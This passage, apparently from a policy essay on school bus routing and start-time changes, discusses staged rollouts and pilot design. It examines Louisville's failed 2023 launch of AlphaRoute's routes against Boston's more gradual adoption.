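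The form of the penalty matters as much as its weight. Goodman lists three possible meanings of equity for start times: sharing the unpopular early slots equally, sharing the disruption equally, or following differences in need. An ordinary change penalty works against the first whenever the current slots are unequal. To share disruption equally, Banerjee and Smilowitz minimize the largest change at any school, then the second largest, and so on. In the 15-school test with split start times, the average change was 19 minutes with this method and 17 when minimizing the total. Minimizing the total left more schools' start times unchanged but tended to move a few much further.

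Their model can also account for differences in need, because the district sets a separate penalty for every school at every possible time. In one test, they weighted a move 30 minutes earlier about one and a half times as heavily as a move 30 minutes later. A penalty can be negative if a school would benefit from moving.

Suppose a well-off school starts at 8:30, a poorer one starts at 7:30, and the district is considering a swap. An ordinary penalty for changing start times counts the swap as two school-hours of change, so it always favours the existing schedule. If the district counts the poorer school's hour as minus one instead, the two hours cancel out and the choice depends on the other goals. But some parents at the poorer school may have found the only job that fits a 7:30 start, and a later start would harm them greatly. The district should ask these parents before it assigns a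 negative penalty.

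## Rolling out in stages

Even after a district has searched its records, interviewed people and shown them drafts, it will have missed some constraints, and some of those will appear only once buses are carrying children. A staged rollout introduces a plan in parts, with a check and a chance to stop between them, so that problems appear while few people depend on the plan. It also catches simple errors, such as a pupil with no assigned bus stop.

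The table sets out five stages. Its thresholds are examples, and a district should choose its own.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What to measure | Who may stop it | Stopping sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper run beside the old plan | Missing pupils, impossible schedules, too few drivers | Pupils without a stop, scheduled lateness, change in each pupil's ride | Head of transport | Any pupil without a stop, or any bus due after the morning bell |
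| Dry run with drivers | Unsafe stops, bad turns, unrealistic timings | Actual minus scheduled minutes on each run | Drivers' supervisors | One run in ten takes longer than the schedule can absorb |
| Pilot at some schools | Effects on families and school staff | Late buses, hours of supervision, pupils who stop riding | Principals of the pilot schools | A child nobody can locate, or one bus in ten still late in week two |
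| Phased launch | Strain on shared buses, drivers and phone lines | Lateness in earlier groups as each new group joins | Superintendent | Earlier groups get worse when a new one joins |
| Full launch with a way back | Rare problems and seasonal ones | All of the above, by school and by type of pupil | School board | An agreed limit broken five days running |

During the paper run, an analyst can also test the model by running last year's routes through the same software and comparing the predicted arrival times with GPS records. If the model predicts that every bus will be on time but the records show them 12 minutes late, the new plan's timings are probably wrong too.

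In a dry run, drivers should follow the real route at the real hour. The buses are empty in August, so someone has to time loading separately, including the time to load wheelchairs.

Before any results arrive, the district should write down which signs would mean stopping the rollout and name the people who can act on them. A week before school opens, people want to avoid a delay and can easily explain away a bad result.

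### Louisville, August 2023

On 9 August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, which has about 96,000 pupils in Louisville, Kentucky, introduced new bus routes, start times and school assignment rules all at once. Some buses never came, and the last children got home near 10 p.m. *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (Schreiner, Lovan and Loller, 2023) quotes a father who said his daughters, in first and third grade, waited half an hour for a morning bus that didn't arrive. The afternoon bus dropped them off at 9:15 p.m., hungry and scared.

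The district cancelled classes for more than a week. It reopened elementary and middle schools on 18 August and high schools on 21 August, according to Government Technology's *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools* (2023).

The district later commissioned an audit. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* describes how the three changes came to depend on one another. The new assignment rules let families in west Louisville choose a school near home, whereas many had been required to send their children across the city. To avoid moving children who had already settled, the district let current pupils keep their old assignments until they reached middle or high school. Buses therefore had to serve two sets of boundaries at once. Staff estimated that this would take 100 extra routes, while AlphaRoute, the district's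 routing contractor, used a model to estimate 125.

The district was already short of drivers. It wanted 650, but staff expected to start the year with about 550. New start times and routes were supposed to close the gap by letting each bus serve more schools. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 routes, and AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses.

The district phased in one of its three changes, the new assignment plan, and this made the other two harder. Staff told Prismatic Services that the plan might not have passed if it had moved current pupils, but nobody showed the school board how running the old and new assignment rules together would affect buses. One staff member expected the second and third years to be worse, because buses would still have to reach the dwindling number of children riding under the old rules.

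In March 2022 district staff also proposed a small first phase for the start times, moving a few schools to a 9:55 start that August. They dropped it that spring in favour of launching everything together in 2023. A first phase could not have tested routes that AlphaRoute had yet to draw, but it could have shown the transport staff how well a later wave of buses worked in practice.

AlphaRoute grew out of the Boston routing project. According to *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023), Bertsimas co-founded the company, and its chief executive, John Hanlon, is a former chief operating officer of Boston's schools.

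### How the timings went wrong

AlphaRoute sent the district a form asking for its objectives and constraints. Some answers had question marks, which Prismatic Services took as a sign that the person filling in the form didn't know the figures in use. AlphaRoute then noted its own settings beside the answers.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
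| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the afternoon bell | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

These differences add up over a morning. Suppose a run has 15 stops and 45 pupils. The stops take 15 × 60 + 45 × 10 = 1,350 seconds, or 22.5 minutes, by the district's figures and half that by AlphaRoute's. If the schedule uses AlphaRoute's figures but the district's are right, a bus due five minutes before the bell arrives about six minutes after it. With no slack in the schedule, the same bus starts its second run 11 minutes late, loses another 11, and arrives about 17 minutes after the second school's bell. At the third school it is nearly half an hour late.

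GPS records from 9 August fit this pattern. Among arrivals with data, 45% came after the bell at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40 and 82% at those starting at 9:40. Some of these late arrivals may be false alarms, because a few places where pupils change buses are close to schools, but that can't explain such a strong trend. "We do not have room for error now," Superintendent Marty Pollio said the following week.

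AlphaRoute's form had no question about how long a wheelchair takes to load, although the industry generally accepts that loading one takes much longer than boarding a pupil who walks on. If securing a chair takes four minutes and the schedule allows 35 seconds, each wheelchair delays the bus by almost three and a half minutes. Nobody at the district seems to have raised the omission, and the transport staff who would have noticed it weren't involved.

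The afternoon schedule let buses reach a school up to 40 minutes after dismissal. Some district staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to allow this only in exceptional cases, which would have been an improvement on the 55 minutes allowed the year before, but AlphaRoute applied it widely. Many buses also had to serve two or more schools that dismissed at the same time, so they could not reach all of them on time. On the first day, 16% of the afternoon arrivals with GPS data came more than 45 minutes after dismissal, and school staff had to look after the children until the buses came.

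### Missing stops and ignored warnings

Prismatic Services reports that AlphaRoute's July routes left out nearly all of two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois Academy, and about 1,500 of the pupils who had kept their old assignments. Special education pupils at five schools also had missing stops. The routes seem to have treated some daycare centres as children's homes, so small children would have had to walk there from a bus stop. One principal said a bus left 40 pupils half a mile from their daycare on the first day.

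Some stops required children to cross multilane roads that had no crosswalk. It was mathematically possible to prevent this, because the model Bertsimas and colleagues built for Boston can exclude any stop that would make a child cross a major road.

The people most likely to notice such problems saw the routes last. The transport director had asked months earlier to join the planning, but the district refused. His staff couldn't review the routes properly until mid-July, and they then worked 35 days in a row trying to repair them. Drivers were used to route sheets of about 12 pages, but the new ones had more than 30 and lacked directions from the bus garage to the first stop. The drivers got no extra time to practise.

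Warnings reached the district's leaders before the launch. In a survey after the event, 77% of principals said they had had major concerns when they first saw their routes, and nearly all of those who did had told somebody. Hindsight may have exaggerated the concerns they remembered, but other evidence dates from before the launch. One school's team pointed out that some buses were due more than an hour after dismissal, and central office told them, in effect, to see what happened on the first day. Several days before opening, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

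That list would have met any sensible criterion for stopping the rollout, but the district had set none and had no plan to fall back on. Families already had their new schools and start times, and the old routes needed more drivers than the district employed. The district could only open late or open a few schools first, which is roughly what it did after the failure.

Spring would have been a better time to stop. The board approved the new start times on 28 March, but AlphaRoute did not deliver its first round of routes until 8 May. The board had therefore committed every family to a timetable six weeks before anyone could check whether buses could serve it.

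Staff also described a plan to run AlphaRoute's software alongside the district's own systems through the autumn, and AlphaRoute confirmed this. Prismatic Services found no training calendar and no date for switching over. The parallel run could have tested the software, but children would already have been riding the routes by then.

### The replies

Pollio took responsibility in the first week. He also told reporters that the district had added thousands of stops to AlphaRoute's routes, without adding the time to serve them, as new pupils enrolled and parents asked for changes. After the audit came out in March 2024, senior staff sent the board a 20-page response accepting all but one of the audit's recommendations, according to LPM News' *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. The exception was a proposal to name a manager for every outside contract,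 and staff said they already do this.

They complained mainly about how Tatia Prieto, Prismatic's founder, had presented the findings to the board. Rob Fulk, who became chief operations officer after the failure, called her statement that the district was short of only 17 drivers "patently false".

AlphaRoute disputed more of the substance. Hanlon told LPM News, Louisville's public radio newsroom, that the company delivered what it meant to be the final routes in May, and that the district then asked for a new version with new data. Emails show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June and that the finished routes were loading into AlphaRoute's system on 10 July. Prieto replied that the district had received the May files only to review stop placement. On either account, the district had about a month with the routes it used.

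The two sides disagree most about the missing stops. Hanlon called the finding about the two schools "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. Prismatic estimated that about 1,250 of the stops the district added were for pupils who had only one of the two, and about 3,000 more were for pupils who had kept their old assignments. Anyone with the July files and that month's enrolment list could settle this by matching them. If the district had run the same check before the launch, it would have known how much repair work it faced.

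AlphaRoute blamed the disruption on 5,000 stops that were added without allowing time for them in the schedule. Prismatic responded that the district had needed many of those stops to correct AlphaRoute's omissions. Both claims can be true, because a necessary stop can still make a bus late if nobody adjusts the schedule.

LPM News' *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that AlphaRoute also argued that Prismatic was a competitor with a conflict of interest. Prismatic does advise districts on routing and start times, and after hearing its presentation, some board members wanted to hire it for the next year's routes. Prieto answered that Prismatic doesn't sell algorithms or routing software and had disclosed in its bid that it worked for a Maryland district.

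The objection is a reason to treat Prismatic's own estimates, such as the number of missing stops, with some caution. It applies less to the halved timings and the GPS data, which come from records that others hold.

Buses were still running late in January 2024, which suggests that "a big learning curve", a district spokesman's explanation for the first day, was not the only cause. That month, Prismatic's staff watched 12 schools in the morning and 14 in the afternoon. At least one bus arrived after the bell at 10 of the 12, and at least one was 15 to 30 minutes late for the afternoon pickup at each of the 14. In April the board voted to cut busing for magnet schools, which draw pupils from across the district. LPM News' *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* notes that the auditors had warned that this would be inequitable.

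### Sorting the failures

Some of Louisville's failures came from unstated constraints, and others were plain errors. The table gives the most likely type of each failure and the earliest stage at which the district could have caught it.

| Failure | Kind | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils and schools without stops (AlphaRoute disputes the scale) | Plain error | Paper run |
| Stops added without extra time | Plain error | Paper run |
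| Late afternoon pickups as a routine | Unstated constraint: stated, by some accounts, but not encoded | Paper run |
| Too little time at ordinary stops | Unstated constraint: stated, but not encoded | Paper run, using old GPS records |
| No extra time for wheelchairs | Unstated constraint: probably too obvious to mention | Dry run |
| Stops across dangerous roads | Unstated constraint: unknown to the designers, or without effect | Dry run |
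| Drivers sent out on unfamiliar routes | Unstated constraint: probably unknown to the designers | Dry run |
| Daycare centres treated as homes | Unstated constraint: probably unknown to the designers | Paper run, if daycare staff see it |
| Leaders ignored warnings | Plain error, by managers | Any stage with a stopping sign |

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A computer can find a pupil without a stop by comparing two lists, and no interview would help. Finding the wheelchair problem takes somebody who has loaded a wheelchair. Nearly all of these failures could have been found before any child boarded a bus, and the paper run, the cheapest stage, would have caught about half of them.

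Louisville's leaders could also have learned from AlphaRoute's earlier customers. Cincinnati's district told Loller and colleagues that it had been dissatisfied with the company's recommendations and had to redo the routes and check each stop in person. Columbus also had a bad start when it began running AlphaRoute's routes in autumn 2022, and it found that it couldn't adjust them quickly with the company's software. Because it had kept a way to return to its previous software, it was able to switch back in the middle of the year.

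### Boston's smaller first step

Boston began using optimized bus routes in 2017, a few months before the start-time plan that it withdrew. The routes that staff drew by hand had needed 650 buses, and the software's routes needed 530. To make the transition smoother, the district took only 50 of the possible 120 buses off the road in the first year, as Bertsimas and colleagues report.

Boston's software found that the city could cut its bus fleet by 18%, but Boston chose not to attempt that at once and cut the fleet by 8%. Louisville went from 731 routes to 567 buses. If each route had needed one bus, that was a 22% cut, larger than the one Boston had decided against making at once.

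Cutting the 50 buses saved almost $5 million a year, or about $100,000 each. At that rate, keeping the other 70 cost Boston around $7 million in the first year, but it gave the fleet room for mistakes. The designers also set the software to have buses reach school 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, even though unloading might take only three, so that a delay on one run would be less likely to delay the next. Average rides stayed at around 23 minutes.

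People who knew the streets could also correct the routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* describes the software's output as a starting point for the district's ten routing staff to adjust. They follow up on routes that often run late and work out directions that a large bus can drive. In Louisville, the equivalent staff first saw the finished routes in July. They had a software training session that month, which Prismatic Services judged insufficient.

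Boston also changed less at once, since it kept school start times and assignment rules the same. When a bus ran late that autumn, the new routes were the only recent change staff had to consider as a cause.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Louisville, which lacked the drivers to keep 70 spare buses on the road. But Louisville could have tried the new routes and start times before introducing the new assignment rules, which by its own estimates added at least 100 routes.

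A rollout can also stall after a cautious first step. Two years in, Boston was using around 620 buses, according to the education news site The 74. The counts may not cover exactly the same fleet, but the district was evidently well above 530. A district that keeps spare buses for the launch should set a date for deciding whether it still needs them.

### What a pilot can miss

A pilot is good at finding common problems but often misses rare ones. The formula for randomly chosen interviews also applies to randomly chosen schools. If a constraint affects 2% of schools, a pilot of 10 has an 18% chance of including at least one affected school, and a pilot of 50 has a 64% chance.

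The formula assumes a very large district. In a district of 150 schools, 2% is three schools, and the chances are slightly better, at 19% and 71%. A random pilot would still need 95 schools, well over half the district, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three.

Choosing schools for their differences works better than choosing at random. The district could include one school with many wheelchair users, one that sends children to several daycare centres, one on a narrow street and one with a large share of families without cars. This covers the difficulties people have already thought of, and adding a few random schools can help find others.

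Problems that involve two schools are harder to catch. Suppose two schools in the district of 150 must not finish at the same time. A random pilot of 10 schools has a 0.4% chance of including both, and a pilot of 50 has an 11% chance. Such problems are common in bus schedules, because a late run at one school delays the next school on the same bus.

A pilot can also be too small to show that spare capacity will run out at full scale. Suppose one bus in ten breaks down or gets lost each morning in the first week, and the district has 20 spare drivers. A pilot with 40 buses has about four failures each morning, and its record looks excellent because the spare drivers cover them all. The full fleet of 560 has about 56 failures, which leaves the children from about 36 buses waiting at the kerb.

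A pilot should therefore include whole groups of schools that share buses, and use only its proportional share of the spare drivers. In the example, that is one or two drivers for the 40 buses. In Louisville, the natural groups would have been the nine bus garages. But AlphaRoute's plan gave most buses different runs in the morning and the afternoon, which often split a child's two journeys between garages, and staff at one garage could not easily find out which other garage handled the return trip. A trial at a single garage would have tested only one of the two journeys for many children.

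The district can make the plan easier to try out by adding a hard constraint that no bus serves schools in two different groups. Solving the model with and without this constraint shows how many extra buses it requires. If it requires five, the district may think they are worth it to be able to stop after the first group. It can drop the constraint once every group is running well.

A pilot is easier to start with volunteer schools, but its results are harder to trust because schools that would struggle with the change may be less likely to volunteer. Suppose a change would be hard for 30 of 100 schools and easy for the other 70. If half of the easy schools volunteer and only a tenth of the hard ones do, the pilot has 35 easy schools and 3 hard ones. About 8% of the pilot schools struggle, so the district concludes that the change is fine for nearly every school, when it would be hard for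 30% of them.

### Choosing the order and keeping a way back

A phased launch works best when the parts are largely independent. Chile introduced centralized school admission region by region, starting in 2016 with Magallanes, a thinly populated region in the far south. It added four more regions in 2017, all the others except Santiago in 2018, and Santiago in 2019. Few families apply to schools in a distant region, so even the first small region could test the whole process, from application to placement. A city's bus network can rarely be divided into parts this independent.

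The order of the phases also affects fairness. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that piecemeal change may favour the best-connected schools. In a staged rollout, those schools can press to go first if they like the new plan and last if they don't. A school that goes last may never have to change, just as Boston's promised rotation of start times never happened. Drawing lots for the order, within groups that share buses, and publishing every phase's date at the outset would make it harder for schools to choose their place or avoid the change. A district should have to cite a stopping sign before it delays any group.

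Staging isn't always worth the trouble. San Francisco changed all its start times in one step in 2021, when its schools were reopening after the pandemic and few families had current routines to disrupt. Running two systems side by side takes staff and buses, as Louisville's two sets of school boundaries showed, and some changes can't be split because the same buses must serve everyone. In those cases, the stages before any child rides are still possible and take the fewest resources.

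The district also has to prepare for a possible return to the old plan by updating the old routes as new pupils join, keeping its old software working and having enough drivers. It should tell families the last date on which it might return to the old arrangements, so that they don't give up a nursery place too soon.

Going back to the old schedule gets harder as time passes. Boston could withdraw its 2017 start times with a letter because they had not yet taken effect. Once a family has found new childcare or changed a shift, going back imposes the burden of moving, k, a second time. A district that reverses in November may hurt the families who did most to adapt in September. Districts should therefore run their strictest checks before the launch and decide within the first few weeks whether to go back.
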